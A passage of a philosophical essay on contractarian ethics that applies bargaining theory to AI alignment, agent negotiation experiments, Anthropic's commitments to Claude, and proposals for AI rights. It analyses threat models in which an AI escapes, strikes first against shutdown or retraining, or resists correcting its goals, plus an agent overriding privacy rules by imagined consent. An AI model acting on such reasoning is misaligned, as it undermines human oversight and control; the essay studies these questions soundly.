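| Share with everyone except the two | 77 | 0 |

The ten do better by sharing with everyone than by sharing with nobody. This would still be true with four permanently inactive people in the group, but not with five, because the ten would then provide too often and receive too seldom. But they do best by sharing only among themselves, which is Eriksson's main objection. Once the inclusive rule is in force, no single provider gains by breaking it, but all ten would gain by replacing it together. Vanderschraaf doesn't explain why self-interested people would set up punishments that force them to share with the other two.

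According to Eriksson, Vanderschraaf claims only that rational people can agree to share equally, not that they will. Van Schoelandt distinguishes three objections that help show how much this achieves. The first is that a morality of mutual advantage can't possibly protect the vulnerable, which the game refutes. The second is that it doesn't guarantee their protection. Van Schoelandt concedes this but argues that a guarantee is too much to ask. The third is that protection is improbable, and whether that is true depends on the details.

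The ten might share with everyone if they couldn't easily tell who was permanently inactive. Sleepers can neither contribute nor retaliate, but people respect their rights because they will wake up. It is harder to tell whether someone who is ill will recover. If finding out left each of the ten worse off by more than 6 a period, they would do better to share without finding out. Eriksson thinks something like this may explain why humans evolved a general inclination to share with the weak. But she thinks people with permanent and severe disabilities are usually easy to identify today.

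Vanderschraaf could stipulate that people must contribute only if they can. Eriksson answers that this would put a moral assumption into the theory, which is what Vanderschraaf accused Gauthier of doing with property rights. The stipulation also doesn't settle who may receive benefits. Vanderschraaf thought that without a contribution requirement, people might have to extend the benefits of justice to embryos and some nonhuman creatures, and that the real danger for his theory was including too much. The game can sustain sharing with anyone who counts as innocent under the rules, so it doesn't determine who should count.

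### Moehler's two levels

Michael Moehler's *Minimal Morality* (2018) proposes a morality with two levels. People who share moral values follow the traditional morality of their community, which can protect anyone they care about. When people's values conflict too deeply for that, they fall back on a minimal morality that each can accept out of self-interest. Moehler designed this second level for difficult people, and in earlier work he allowed the parties to feel envy and hatred.

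Carers may do fairly well even at the minimal level, because Moehler points to the value of unpaid and underpaid work such as housework, caregiving and volunteering. He also makes a Hobbesian case for a "productivist" state. If such a state invests in people's ability to produce, it will help those who could contribute if they had training or equipment. But Van Schoelandt notes that Moehler's terms depend on the bargaining positions of people with different productive capacities, so Beth could still end up with little.

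Alice would have to rely on the traditional level. If her village believes in looking after her, it will. But suppose the village shares a hospital with a town that has no such belief, and the two disagree about who should pay for her treatment. They will settle the matter at the minimal level, where her treatment counts only as something the villagers want. The villagers may have to give up something else to get it, as Bob did for Rosko.

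### Adding sympathy to the bargain

Hume thought we would owe his weaker creatures duties of humanity rather than justice. Sugden argues that Hume did not consider these duties less binding. A father's duty to care for his children is presumably as strict as his duty to repay a debt, and Hume wrote that the rich have a moral obligation to share what they don't need with people in want. In eighteenth-century Britain, the law required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants out of local property taxes. For Hume, the two kinds of duty come from different feelings. People sympathize directly with a hungry child, but they come to disapprove of theft only after seeing that everyone benefits from rules about property.

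Sugden uses this distinction to reinterpret Vanderschraaf's result. Before the welfare state, workers in some British communities took up a collection whenever one of them was too sick to work. In Sugden's model, a worker who fails to contribute loses his good standing and gets no help until he has contributed again. The group can treat members who are permanently unable to pay as always in good standing, and if there are few of them, the others still have a selfish reason to keep contributing.

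Sugden doubts that the workers' relationship with members who can't contribute is mutually advantageous, because two self-interested people would never start such an arrangement if one of them couldn't help the other. But once the collections exist, the workers can easily move from "everyone who is not sick should contribute" to "everyone who is not sick should contribute if they can". They may also feel that it would be inhumane to exclude a colleague who can't pay through no fault of his own. They adopt the second rule out of habit or sympathy, and self-interest then helps to sustain it.

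Bargaining can also help people act on sympathy they already have. Suppose Alice's care costs $40,000 a year, and each of 1,000 villagers would pay up to $60 a year to know that she was well looked after. None of them could pay for it alone, and each would rather leave it to the others. If they agree on a compulsory tax of $40 a year, each gets something they value more than the money. If each would pay only $30, they would not agree to the tax.

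An error theorist can accept duties that rest on what people feel. But a contractarian who relies on them concedes that self-interest supports only part of the morality most people want, so he can no longer claim that even a completely selfish person has reason to accept all of it. The villagers also owe the tax to one another, so Alice has no claim against a villager who doesn't pay unless they choose to give her a standing of her own, as Bob did for his dog. If they stop caring about her, she can't do anything about it. European settlers were capable of sympathy, but by Hume's account many set it aside when it got in their way.

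The concession is hard to limit to people like Alice. If the villagers' sympathy is a good enough reason to feed someone who produces 10, it can also be a reason to pay Beth more than the 30 she would settle for. Contractualists ask for much the same thing when they appeal to people's wish to live as equals.

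## Whether a bargain among people could specify how AI behaves

People who settle their morality by agreement could also agree on how AI systems should behave. AI alignment is the effort to make such systems follow people's values, which is harder because those values differ. Some researchers propose aligning AI with norms that people would accept despite their differences. They call this contractualist alignment, although some versions rest on mutual benefit and are closer to contractarianism.

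### Norms instead of a summed score

The main alternative is to add up everyone's preferences. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, trace its theoretical appeal to a theorem of Harsanyi's. Suppose that everyone shares the same beliefs about the facts, and that each person and the AI system have preferences consistent enough to express as utilities. If the system also prefers one outcome to another whenever everybody does, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs:

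U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Developers do something similar when they train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. Developers usually pool the comparisons of many people, which amounts to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option more points the higher each voter ranks it.

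Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that such a total may not measure anything people care about. If a company asks users whether they would enjoy a model that writes out copyrighted stories, most may say yes, but this doesn't settle whether the copyright holders should have a veto. If most people rating answers overlook antisemitic tropes, a model trained on their ratings will probably cause harm. Optimizing the total for all of humanity would also be computationally intractable, and companies under market pressure have little incentive to build a system equally benevolent to everyone.

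One proposal is for people to negotiate separate norms for each role an AI system fills, so that a tutoring system and one that screens loan applications would have different standards. A general-purpose assistant would have to meet the standard of a good assistant, which respects its user's choices but may refuse to harm others. People who disagree about religion or politics may still want much the same things from a tutor. An error theorist can easily accept this proposal, because nobody has to find the true morality first and each party can accept the norms for its own reasons.

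Levine and colleagues add, in their paper on alignment, that thinking about agreement can show when to make an exception to a rule. Suppose a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but the hosts of a New Year's Eve party have invited all their neighbors, who are happy for it to go on late. A police officer who doesn't know this will reasonably stop the party. An AI system that had this information and treated the ban as a substitute for an agreement among neighbors could recommend letting the party continue. Levine and colleagues would also use hypothetical agreement to limit what an assistant does for its user at other people's expense.

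### A formula that counts the cost of thinking

Nobody can assemble all the affected people for every decision an AI system makes. Levine and colleagues therefore want systems to approximate the agreement, as they think people do in everyday moral judgment. Their ideal is the arrangement x with the largest Nash product:

Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x)

Each Δu is one affected person's gain over his or her fallback. The system doesn't search for the best arrangement directly. It chooses a method, m, such as following a rule or simulating a negotiation, and the method leads to an arrangement, xₘ. Each method has a cost, C, which includes computing and any effort spent asking people what they want. The system should choose the method with the highest expected value of:

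Nash product of xₘ − C(m, xₘ)

The table gives an invented example in which following a rule costs 1 and simulating a negotiation costs 10.

| | Follow the rule | Simulate the negotiation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary case | 95 − 1 = 94 | 100 − 10 = 90 |
| Unusual case | 40 − 1 = 39 | 100 − 10 = 90 |

The system follows the rule in the ordinary case because negotiating would improve the result by only 5 and cost 9 more. In the unusual case, the rule works badly enough that negotiating is worth the cost.

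However, subtracting the cost introduces a problem that Nash's solution doesn't have. Suppose we double one person's utility numbers, which for Nash changes only the unit. The products in the ordinary case become 190 and 200, and the totals become 189 for the rule and 190 for the negotiation. The system now simulates a negotiation, although nobody's preferences have changed. The number of people also matters. If everyone gains 10, the product is 100 for two people and 1,000 for three, so the same cost counts for much less in the larger group.

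Designers could fix the first problem by using the logarithm of the product, since changing a unit would then add the same amount to every option. They would still have to decide how much computing a given improvement is worth. Levine and colleagues present their formula as one of several possibilities, so the flaw in it doesn't count against the general idea.

### What the experiment tested

Levine and colleagues tried the idea on 240 cases in which an AI agent has to decide whether to break a rule. In one, an assistant is managing a project that, if it succeeds, will bring the team a $1.2 million bonus pool and two years of job security. The assistant needs an old work email from the private archive of Chloe, a team member who is traveling and can't be reached. The rule is that it generally shouldn't search colleagues' archives.

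Half the cases are hard because breaking the rule would do little harm and benefit everyone, including the person the rule protects. In the other half, breaking it would do more harm and bring a small benefit to one person. The researchers gave the cases to four models (DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, o3 and o4-mini) using four styles of prompt.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Length of answers |
|---|---|---|
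| Answer yes or no | Fairly good, lower on hard cases | Shortest |
| Apply the obvious rules | High on easy cases, low on hard ones | Short |
| Simulate a negotiation | Nearly perfect | Longest |
| Choose between rules and negotiation | High on easy cases, in between on hard ones | In between |

In Chloe's case, DeepSeek R1 answered no when told to apply rules and yes when told to simulate a negotiation. The smallest model, o4-mini, benefited most from being told to choose a method.

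"Accuracy" here means agreement with the researchers' own answers, which they based on what would benefit everyone. The negotiation prompt told the models to work out what would benefit everyone and to treat the result as the moral answer. The near-perfect score therefore shows that models can reach the researchers' conclusions by using the same reasoning, but not that the people in Chloe's position would agree.

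In every hard case, the correct answer was to break the rule, so a better test would include cases where breaking it only appears to benefit everyone. For example, Chloe might keep letters from her doctor in the same archive, and care more about keeping colleagues out of the archive than about her bonus. The assistant is imagining her consent while working for her director, who wants the email, so it could easily overestimate how far she agrees, as human negotiators do.

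Levine and colleagues also prompted the models to assume that their answer wouldn't set a precedent. This is a strange assumption for an AI system, since a developer may run thousands of copies that all reason alike. If assistants open private archives whenever they expect the owner to approve, employees will stop relying on the archives being private. The researchers list universalization, asking what would happen if everyone did the same, among the methods a system could use. They didn't test it here, though it might have favored the rule.

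### Whose fallback, and how they came by it

Even a perfect simulation would reproduce the parties' bargaining power. Suppose an AI system sets the terms between a landlord and a tenant, who have 100 units to divide if they reach a deal. Without a deal, the tenant gets 10 and the landlord gets 50, so they have 40 units to gain by agreeing. If both value units at face value, the Nash product is largest when each gains 20, which gives the tenant 30 and the landlord 70.

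| Landlord's fallback | Units to gain | Tenant gets | Landlord gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| 70 | 20 | 20 | 80 |

When the landlord's fallback rises to 70, the tenant's share falls from 30 to 20, whether the landlord raised it by renovating the flat or by blocking the construction of new homes so that other tenants are desperate. Levine and colleagues require that the agreement be free of deception, manipulation and coercion, but this applies only to how people reach the agreement, not to how they got their fallbacks.

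A designer could add something like Gauthier's Lockean proviso, which would discount fallbacks that people got by making others worse off. The system would then have to investigate how people got every fallback, which is difficult even for courts. The designer would also be adding a moral rule before anyone had bargained, and Rompikuntla and Shivnekar would take this as further evidence that unequal bargains need outside standards of fairness.

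Using software to set the terms could make power matter more than it does now. Binmore pointed out that people's sense of fairness changes slowly, which gives the weak some protection when others suddenly become stronger. A system that recalculated the Nash solution from each party's current fallback would remove this delay. If it managed a million tenancies, a housing shortage could worsen the terms for every tenant within a day.

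People may also object to the results, as many participants did when Malter and Metcalfe asked them about bargaining solutions. A company that defended its software by saying rational bargainers would have agreed to the terms probably wouldn't satisfy everyone.

### Who is in the product

The formula also has a difficulty with people who can't gain. Suppose the landlord and the tenant are considering a workshop on the property, and a next-door neighbor would get nothing from it.

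| Arrangement | Landlord's gain | Tenant's gain | Neighbor's gain | Product without neighbor | Product with neighbor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No workshop | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quiet workshop | 20 | 20 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Noisy workshop | 25 | 25 | −30 | 625 | −18,750 |

If the system leaves the neighbor out, it chooses the noisy workshop, however much the noise hurts her. If it includes her, the quiet workshop scores no better than no workshop, because the score multiplies people's gains and hers is zero. Including anyone whom no arrangement can benefit gives every harmless option the same score of zero. An agreement under which two people each lose 5 would score 25, because multiplying two negative numbers gives a positive one, so designers have to rule out losses separately.

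The designers could multiply only the gains of those who can benefit and forbid making anyone else worse off. The system would then choose the quiet workshop. The rule is sensible, but it gives every bystander a veto, even one who would lose only a little from a new hospital. To avoid that, the designers would have to let the others compensate her or decide how much harm she must accept.

Levine and colleagues count everyone an arrangement affects, not only those who can contribute. But this doesn't much help someone like Alice, whose care costs the others more than she produces. Unless the others care about her, a system looking for mutual benefit will find no arrangement that benefits both her and them. Lloyd identified animals and future generations as difficulties for the theory as an account of human judgment. They are at least as difficult for the design of an AI, since a programmer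 has to decide whether to include them and what their fallbacks are.

### Deliberating impartially

Gabriel and Franklin (2026), in *Fair contracts for artificial intelligence?*, suggest revising the theory to center on impartial deliberation. They would use this version to identify principles for alignment and to guide AI systems' moral reasoning efficiently. Both also co-wrote the alignment proposal, which allows for other ideals, such as Scanlon's principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

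Iason Gabriel had already argued for treating alignment as a question of fairness. In *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), he and Keeling argue that two common aims for AI systems (following human intentions, and being helpful, honest and harmless) each give too little guidance when a system affects several parties. They also argue that the usual justifications for these aims are of the wrong kind. A landlord's assistant can be helpful and honest to him while it negotiates his tenant down to 20, so helpfulness and honesty alone don't determine what it owes her.

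Deliberating impartially means setting aside who benefits from a principle. Laura Weidinger and colleagues had earlier tried a version of this with Rawls's veil of ignorance, in five studies with 2,508 participants reported in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023). In a game about harvesting trees, some players had dense fields and others sparse ones. Participants chose whether an AI assistant should help the worst-off players or raise the group's total harvest by concentrating on the best fields.

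People who didn't know which field they would get chose to help the worst off more often than people who knew. They were also more likely to stand by their choice later, when they knew their position and could gain by changing their minds. Their attitudes to risk didn't adequately explain their choices, and they mentioned fairness more often than the others. This fits Barry's suspicion that people who choose Rawls's principles behind the veil already have an idea of justice.

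The studies give an error theorist useful evidence about what people want. They suggest that many people want, to some degree, to treat others as equals, and that a simple procedure can bring this out. But the stakes were small, and the researchers supplied the two principles. The participants didn't have to find terms that a powerful party would accept.

The main weakness of impartial deliberation in the landlord's case is that he may do better by rejecting its result. If he and the tenant didn't know which of them owned the flat, and both disliked risk, they would probably agree to split the 100 units evenly. A landlord who can get 70 elsewhere would lose 20 by accepting 50. A developer can train an AI system to recommend an even split, but the landlord can switch to a different system.

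Impartial principles have a better chance where nobody can easily leave, as when a public hospital uses software to rank patients on its waiting list. They could also work in the housing market if a law applied them to every landlord's software. Supporters would need enough power to pass the law, but not each landlord's consent.

### When agents bargain for people

People could each send an AI agent to negotiate for them, instead of asking one system to imagine the negotiation. Nash assumed the two bargainers were equally skilled, and Gauthier gave everyone an ideally rational representative. Those assumptions would be more realistic if everyone had an excellent agent. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 have mostly tested what happens when some agents are better than others.

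Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models bargain over the prices of real cars, homes and electronic devices. When buying from DeepSeek-R1, weaker models paid 1 to 2 percent more than a second copy of DeepSeek-R1 did. When selling to it, they received 7 to 14 percent less. The seller's profit can fall by a much larger percentage. If an item costs the seller 80 and would have sold for 100, a price 14 percent lower reduces the profit from 20 to 6.

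The agents also made mistakes that bargaining theory doesn't predict. Buyers with large budgets tended to accept the first affordable price, while buyers with small budgets pushed for bigger discounts. Some agents revealed their budgets and then paid more than the retail price. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, exceeded its budget in about 12 percent of cases. These models are old, and newer ones may avoid such errors. But Zhu and colleagues also found that larger models got better deals than smaller ones from the same family, so people who can pay for a better model may keep an advantage even as all the models improve.

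*Project Deal* (Anthropic, 2026) tested this by having Claude models buy and sell real belongings for 69 of the company's employees, who couldn't intervene once trading began. The agents made 186 deals in the market whose trades the company carried out. In two parallel markets, the company secretly gave some people Claude Opus 4.5 and others the smaller Haiku 4.5. Opus got $2.68 more for the same item as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, which are substantial differences given the median price of $12. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

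People with Haiku didn't seem to notice that their terms were worse. They rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had a different model in each mixed market, 11 preferred the results they got with Haiku. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference to prices. The participants were volunteers who worked together, and a market of companies might be harsher. But people who don't know that their terms are worse have no reason to ask for better ones, so their consent is weaker evidence that the terms are the best they could get.

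Delegating to an AI can also help the other side. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), people negotiated with help from AI advisors, coaches or delegates. Trades that people proposed without help created more joint benefit in games with delegates than in games with advisors or coaches. In the games with delegates, people who didn't use them did better, on average, than people who did. A stronger agent therefore doesn't always gain at the expense of people without one, especially when both sides can still gain.

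Someone who bargains through an agent may get less simply because others know the agent is an AI. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (2026), some players were labeled as having an AI negotiate on someone's behalf. Players labeled human offered them about 2.5 points on average, compared with 3.2 for other players labeled human. Players labeled AI made nearly the same distinction. This would disadvantage someone who needs an agent because she can't negotiate well herself.

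Some models also adjust poorly to bargaining power. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) had models negotiate the price of a house. In one version, the buyer is in a weak position, with small children, a need to move soon and no other house found. Without details about the house, GPT-4o-mini and o4-mini settled on about $225,000 whichever side was stronger. A model that ignores fallbacks can't be relied on to calculate a Nash solution, though a tenant might welcome an agent that ignored the landlord's power. If designers want fallbacks not to count, they should choose that openly rather than leave it to a model's default behavior.

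*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two possible remedies for inequality between AI agents: giving everyone access to a basic agent, or giving agents credentials so that each deals only with others of similar ability. It also predicts that agents will reduce some inequalities, particularly the imbalance of power between online platforms and their users.

Either remedy would bring the parties closer to the equal skill that Nash assumed, but not to equal bargaining power. Two equally skilled agents would still give the tenant 20 if the landlord could get 70 elsewhere. Differences between the people they represent may also matter. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Imas and colleagues in which the results of delegated negotiations still varied substantially from user to user.

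### Who chooses the parties, the fallbacks and the solution

Before a system can apply the Nash product, someone has to list the parties, estimate their fallbacks and choose that solution over others. At present, the designer normally makes such choices. *Bargaining Over Bias* notes that designers almost always act alone in setting fairness requirements, such as how much worse a system may perform for one group than for another.

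The paper simulates 20 stakeholders negotiating over these requirements for 150 rounds. They never reached an agreement when unanimity was required, but always did under a procedure that starts from the median position and then applies Nash bargaining. That procedure gave them a total satisfaction of 4.06, compared with 2.54 for Nash bargaining alone.

That comparison also depends on the choice to add up satisfaction, as a utilitarian would, whereas the Nash solution multiplies gains and so may do badly on a test of totals. A drawback of the median is that if 11 of the 20 stakeholders want roughly the same thing, it stays near their position however strongly the other nine object. The failure of unanimity matters more for a contractarian, because a procedure that can overrule people can't guarantee that each of them gains. But outsiders can at least check whether the designer carried out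 the median stage correctly.

A company that builds AI systems would be a powerful party to any negotiation about them. If the talks fail, it can often release its system anyway, while users can only accept it or do without, and bystanders may not even have that choice. Because the company has the better fallback, a bargain would give it much of what it wanted. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want all relevant stakeholders to negotiate the norms, but whoever decides which stakeholders are relevant would influence the result before talks began.

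In an essay on Gabriel's work, Bashir similarly criticizes fair procedures, arguing that Gabriel largely sets aside the question of who controls them and that the approach would succeed if the people in charge were fairly benign. Adding another procedure to choose the first raises the same question about the new one. An error theorist can't settle that question by appealing to the correct procedure, because she thinks there isn't one. She can ask which procedures people would comply with and whether those procedures would protect what she cares about.

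Levine and colleagues suggest taking many of the rules from existing democratic processes, and using citizens' assemblies or other direct negotiation for new problems. This is practical because people already comply with most laws. It also changes the terms of the bargain, because an election gives the landlord and the tenant one vote each, however well either could do without an agreement. Wealthy people can still influence elections, and a legislature may neglect foreigners, animals and people not yet born. A company that sells the same system in many countries would also have to decide which country's rules to follow when they conflict, and it would have its own reasons to prefer some.

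## When AI systems are parties to the bargain

In the cases discussed so far, AI systems work out terms for people or negotiate on their behalf. An AI system with goals of its own could also bargain for itself. People might give it something because they care about its interests, or because they want something from it that they can't simply take.

### Sharing from care and trading from power

Suppose a company and an AI system can produce 100 units together. Without a deal, the company would get 60 by using another system and would shut this one down, leaving it with nothing. If each party values every unit equally, the Nash solution splits the gain of 40 evenly.

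| Company's fallback | AI's fallback | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 20 |
| 98 | 0 | 1 |
| 60 | 30 | 35 |

In the second row, the company has found a replacement that is nearly as good. In the third, the AI could escape and get 30 by itself. Both changes matter a lot to a trader, but not to someone who wants to help the AI for its own sake. If the AI can suffer, it suffers just as much when the company has a good replacement.

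The two approaches can therefore give opposite results. An AI that is dangerous but feels nothing would benefit from trade but get nothing from care. An AI that suffers but can't resist or withhold its work would have to rely on care. An error theorist doesn't think either deal is objectively fair, but she can still decide which kind she wants people to offer.

It is also unclear whether copies of an AI would count as one party or several. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, suggest treating many copies as one decision-maker if they share the same goals and can coordinate. The number of parties affects the terms of the bargain. If the AI in the first row counted as three parties, each with a veto, the Nash solution would divide the gain of 40 into four equal parts, so the three copies would get 30 in total.

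### What a developer gives to a weaker party

The law treats AI systems as property, so their owners may copy, modify or delete them. Developers can also change a system's preferences, a power that nobody had over the weaker creatures Hume imagined. If a model requests better terms, its developer can retrain it to stop, whereas an employer would have to pay or persuade a worker who did the same. A model's consent is therefore weak evidence that the terms are good for it, and mutual advantage alone secures very little for it.

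In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the company Anthropic sets out the values and behavior it wants its Claude models to have, and it uses the document in training them. It acknowledges "important asymmetries of information (and of power more generally)" between itself and Claude. It asks Claude not to resist retraining or shutdown by lying, sabotage or escape, though Claude may object openly and refuse to take part in projects it finds abhorrent. In turn, Anthropic says it will try to explain its reasoning, seek Claude's feedback on major decisions that affect it, give Claude's interests appropriate weight, and allow Claude more autonomy as trust increases.

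Claude's side of this apparent exchange is unconditional. Anthropic wants Claude to value safety for its own sake, even if Claude rejects the company's reasons for it. So Claude is not supposed to resist oversight if Anthropic breaks its word. Anthropic also admits that Claude differs from an employee in its rights, compensation and the kind of consent it has given. Several Claude models commented on drafts of the document, but Anthropic had trained those models, so their approval is weak evidence that an independent party would have accepted the terms.

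Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) of every model it has deployed for as long as the company exists, except in extreme cases such as a legal order to delete them. It has committed to interviewing models before retiring them and recording their preferences about future models. It has also let some models end conversations with abusive users. *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects* (Goa, 2026) reports that the company's usage policy has banned "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward Claude since November 12, 2026. The ban covers only extreme cases and exempts ordinary frustration, dark fiction and testing.

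These measures are more like care than trade, since Claude gave up nothing to get them and couldn't stop Anthropic from withdrawing them. Anthropic is unsure whether Claude has interests that matter morally, and apologizes for any unnecessary burdens it is imposing if Claude does. It also says it must balance Claude's preferences against its commercial strategy. Anthropic asks, "What do Claude and Anthropic owe each other?" and leaves the question open.

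Salib and Goldstein doubt that people's care for AI systems will reliably protect them. They point out that factory farming is legal and common even though many animals can suffer, and that many consumers will pay little to prevent it.

A weak AI may still be able to sell the truth about itself. If a model has picked up goals its developer doesn't want, the developer would pay to find out. But the model has to reveal its goals to earn the payment, and the developer could then retrain it and keep the money. A record of kept promises would help, because later models might learn about it from their training data. The developer would then have a selfish reason to pay, as long as it values the honesty of future models more than what it would save by cheating this one. With better methods of detecting hidden goals, the developer would pay less for the information.

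### Trade as an alternative to war

Salib and Goldstein are mainly concerned with stronger systems, AIs of roughly human ability, with a wide margin on either side, whose goals differ from those of their makers. Such an AI could do people great harm but might lose a war against them, much like Hobbes's roughly equal people. Its owner would want to retrain it or replace it with a more obedient system. If the AI expects this, it has a reason to strike first, and if people expect the AI to strike, they have a reason to strike before it does.

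In the table, the first number is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans'. Attacks by humans include shutting the AI down, retraining it and taking complete control of it.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **AI leaves humans alone** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack. A peace treaty wouldn't help, because if one side broke it and won, no independent court would be left to enforce it.

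Humans could instead give the AI a right not to be deleted while still making it work for them. Suppose this raises the payoff of an AI that obeys from 0 to 1,500 and leaves humans with 3,500. The AI would rather obey than fight, and humans would rather exploit it than leave it alone. But this solution is fragile. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans would have to give the AI more than 1,000 to stop it from fighting, which would leave them with less than 3,000. They would prefer to leave it alone, and the AI would then do best by attacking. The AI also has reason to doubt that people would go on respecting a right that lowers their own payoff.

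Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations already can. An AI could design a vaccine in return for computing time to use as it liked. Courts can enforce a deal of that size. If each deal gives each side 3 units, both will have 5,001 units after 1,667 deals, more than either could get by attacking. Salib and Goldstein cite research suggesting that trade promotes peace: Indian cities with a history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious conflict today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace.

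The model ignores discounting, which gives less weight to later gains. Salib and Goldstein think that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed, but it could also remove the incentive to trade. If every deal has more than a 0.06 percent chance of being the last, the expected total from trading is less than 5,000, so attacking yields more. The figures are only illustrative, and a real economy could involve billions of deals, but both sides would still have to expect trade to remain valuable for a long time. If the AI knew when people would stop being useful, cooperation could unravel backward from that date, as it did for the farmer who was about to emigrate.

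Even when trade is worth more than war, each side does best to attack if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein think legal rights would help here too, by signaling that people intend to cooperate.

### What people could still sell

An AI that is better than people at every task might still hire them. Suppose it is short of computer chips, and repairing a server would use an hour of computing that it could spend on research worth 1,000 to it. A person takes five times as long to do the repair, but accepts payment in goods that cost the AI only 300 to make. The AI gains 700 by hiring her. Economists call this comparative advantage. The advantage doesn't disappear as the AI improves, because each hour of its computing becomes more valuable.

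Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that this works only if paying people doesn't use up the resource the AI is short of. People need energy but not advanced chips. An AI short of energy would do better to make the repair itself and take the power that keeps people alive.

People may also gain from trading with an AI without earning enough to live on. A person whose work is worth less to the AI than what she needs to survive is in the same position as Alice, whose self-interested neighbors had no reason to support her. Such a person could live on what she owns, but trade gives the AI a reason to respect her property only if the AI would lose more than it gained by seizing it.

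Salib and Goldstein accept that if an AI were so powerful that it would lose almost nothing by going to war and people could do nothing useful for it, "we are dead either way," with or without AI rights. A weaker AI might also use its property to become that powerful. They would therefore forbid AIs to improve themselves without oversight or to invest in weapons and political influence, and would require them to disclose information to regulators. Fines could deter an AI that owned something, but not one that expected people to destroy it anyway, because it would have nothing to lose. They also suggest a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than people.

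All of this is meant to keep the parties roughly equal in power. Salib and Goldstein argue that giving AIs rights is likely to reduce the danger overall, because war is practically certain without rights and granting them would at worst delay it. That conclusion depends on the payoffs they chose. If people could have controlled or retrained the AI without a war, giving it property might create a threat they would otherwise have avoided.

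### Losing influence without a war

People could also lose their bargaining power even if everyone obeys the law. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Companies need workers, whose wages let them spend as consumers. States need taxpayers and soldiers, which historically gave them a reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd.

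Suppose a state collects 100 units in tax, 90 of them from workers, and would lose half of that 90 if it let the workers' schools decay. The schools cost 20 units and protect 45, so a ruler who cares only about revenue will pay for them. If taxes on AI companies later supply 90 of the 100 units, the schools protect only 5, and the same ruler will close them. Kulveit and colleagues compare this situation to that of states funded by oil, which can give their citizens less attention.

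Governments could tax AI profits and give everyone an income. People might then be richer than they are now, but they would depend on a state that no longer needed them as workers or soldiers. Voters could insist on keeping the payments, as pensioners do today without working or serving in the army. However, pensioners have the support of workers who expect to grow old themselves. A state that did not need its people's labour or military service, and could use AI to predict and suppress protests, would risk much less by ignoring an election.

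This argument complicates Salib and Goldstein's proposal, because people could lose their influence through peaceful trade. Each contract can benefit both sides while harming someone else. If AI systems can own property, they may outbid people for land and energy, and a family that can no longer afford its home has no claim against the buyer. The same could happen if companies owned the AI systems, so refusing to give AIs rights wouldn't prevent it.

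*AI Rights for Human Safety* also contains a possible reply. When machines make some goods very cheap, people may spend a larger share of their income on things that still require slow human work. As farming and manufacturing became more efficient, their share of the economy shrank in this way. Such spending could keep wages up for as long as some valuable work remains hard to automate, but it wouldn't restore the influence people get from serving as soldiers and police officers.

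*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) raises a different objection to this scenario and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, which is that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. An interruption would give people more time to strengthen their institutions. But Kulveit and colleagues' main argument requires only that AI eventually replaces most human labor, so a pause would postpone the problem without solving it.

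### Why would a stronger AI keep its word?

An AI that cared only about its own advantage would have no reason to keep agreements with people who could neither help nor hurt it. Gauthier's constrained maximizers benefit from their disposition to keep fair agreements only because others reward it. Once nobody could reward that disposition, a selfish AI that could retrain itself would do better to get rid of it.

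A strong AI might hold back if it expected a stronger one to replace it. AIs could then want a rule that the strong look after those they overtake, for much the same reason people want insurance. But they would do better with a rule that protected only other AIs, just as the contributors in Vanderschraaf's game did best by sharing only among themselves.

While people still control how AI systems are trained, they could instead train those systems to care about people. Anthropic hopes that Claude will genuinely care about people and good outcomes. It admits that its training methods are imprecise, and it asks Claude to value safety for its own sake partly as a safeguard in case the training fails to produce that care. It also compares Claude's firmest rules to a promise that someone keeps after circumstances have changed, because she wants to be a person who keeps her word.

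A contractarian can explain why people would agree to build an AI that cares about them, since each of them gains from it. Mackie's soldiers wanted a sense of honor for a similar reason. But a soldier's honor helped protect him, whereas the AI's concern for people mainly protects them. The AI would treat people well because it cared about them, whether or not it gained anything, so its own reasons fall outside contractarianism.

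Such an AI would also have a reason to go on caring. If it considered making itself selfish, it would see that people would suffer as a result, and that would count against the change. But if training had mistakenly taught it to care about people's approval instead of their welfare, it might resist correcting that mistake for the same kind of reason.

People's safety would then depend on the AI's goodwill, much as Claude's treatment now depends on Anthropic's. Unlike Hume's weaker creatures, people can shape the AI before it becomes stronger than they are. But they still have to agree on whom it should care about, and they will bargain over that with the power they have now. Its owners could get an AI that looks after them and their customers, while Alice would again need someone to ask that she be included.
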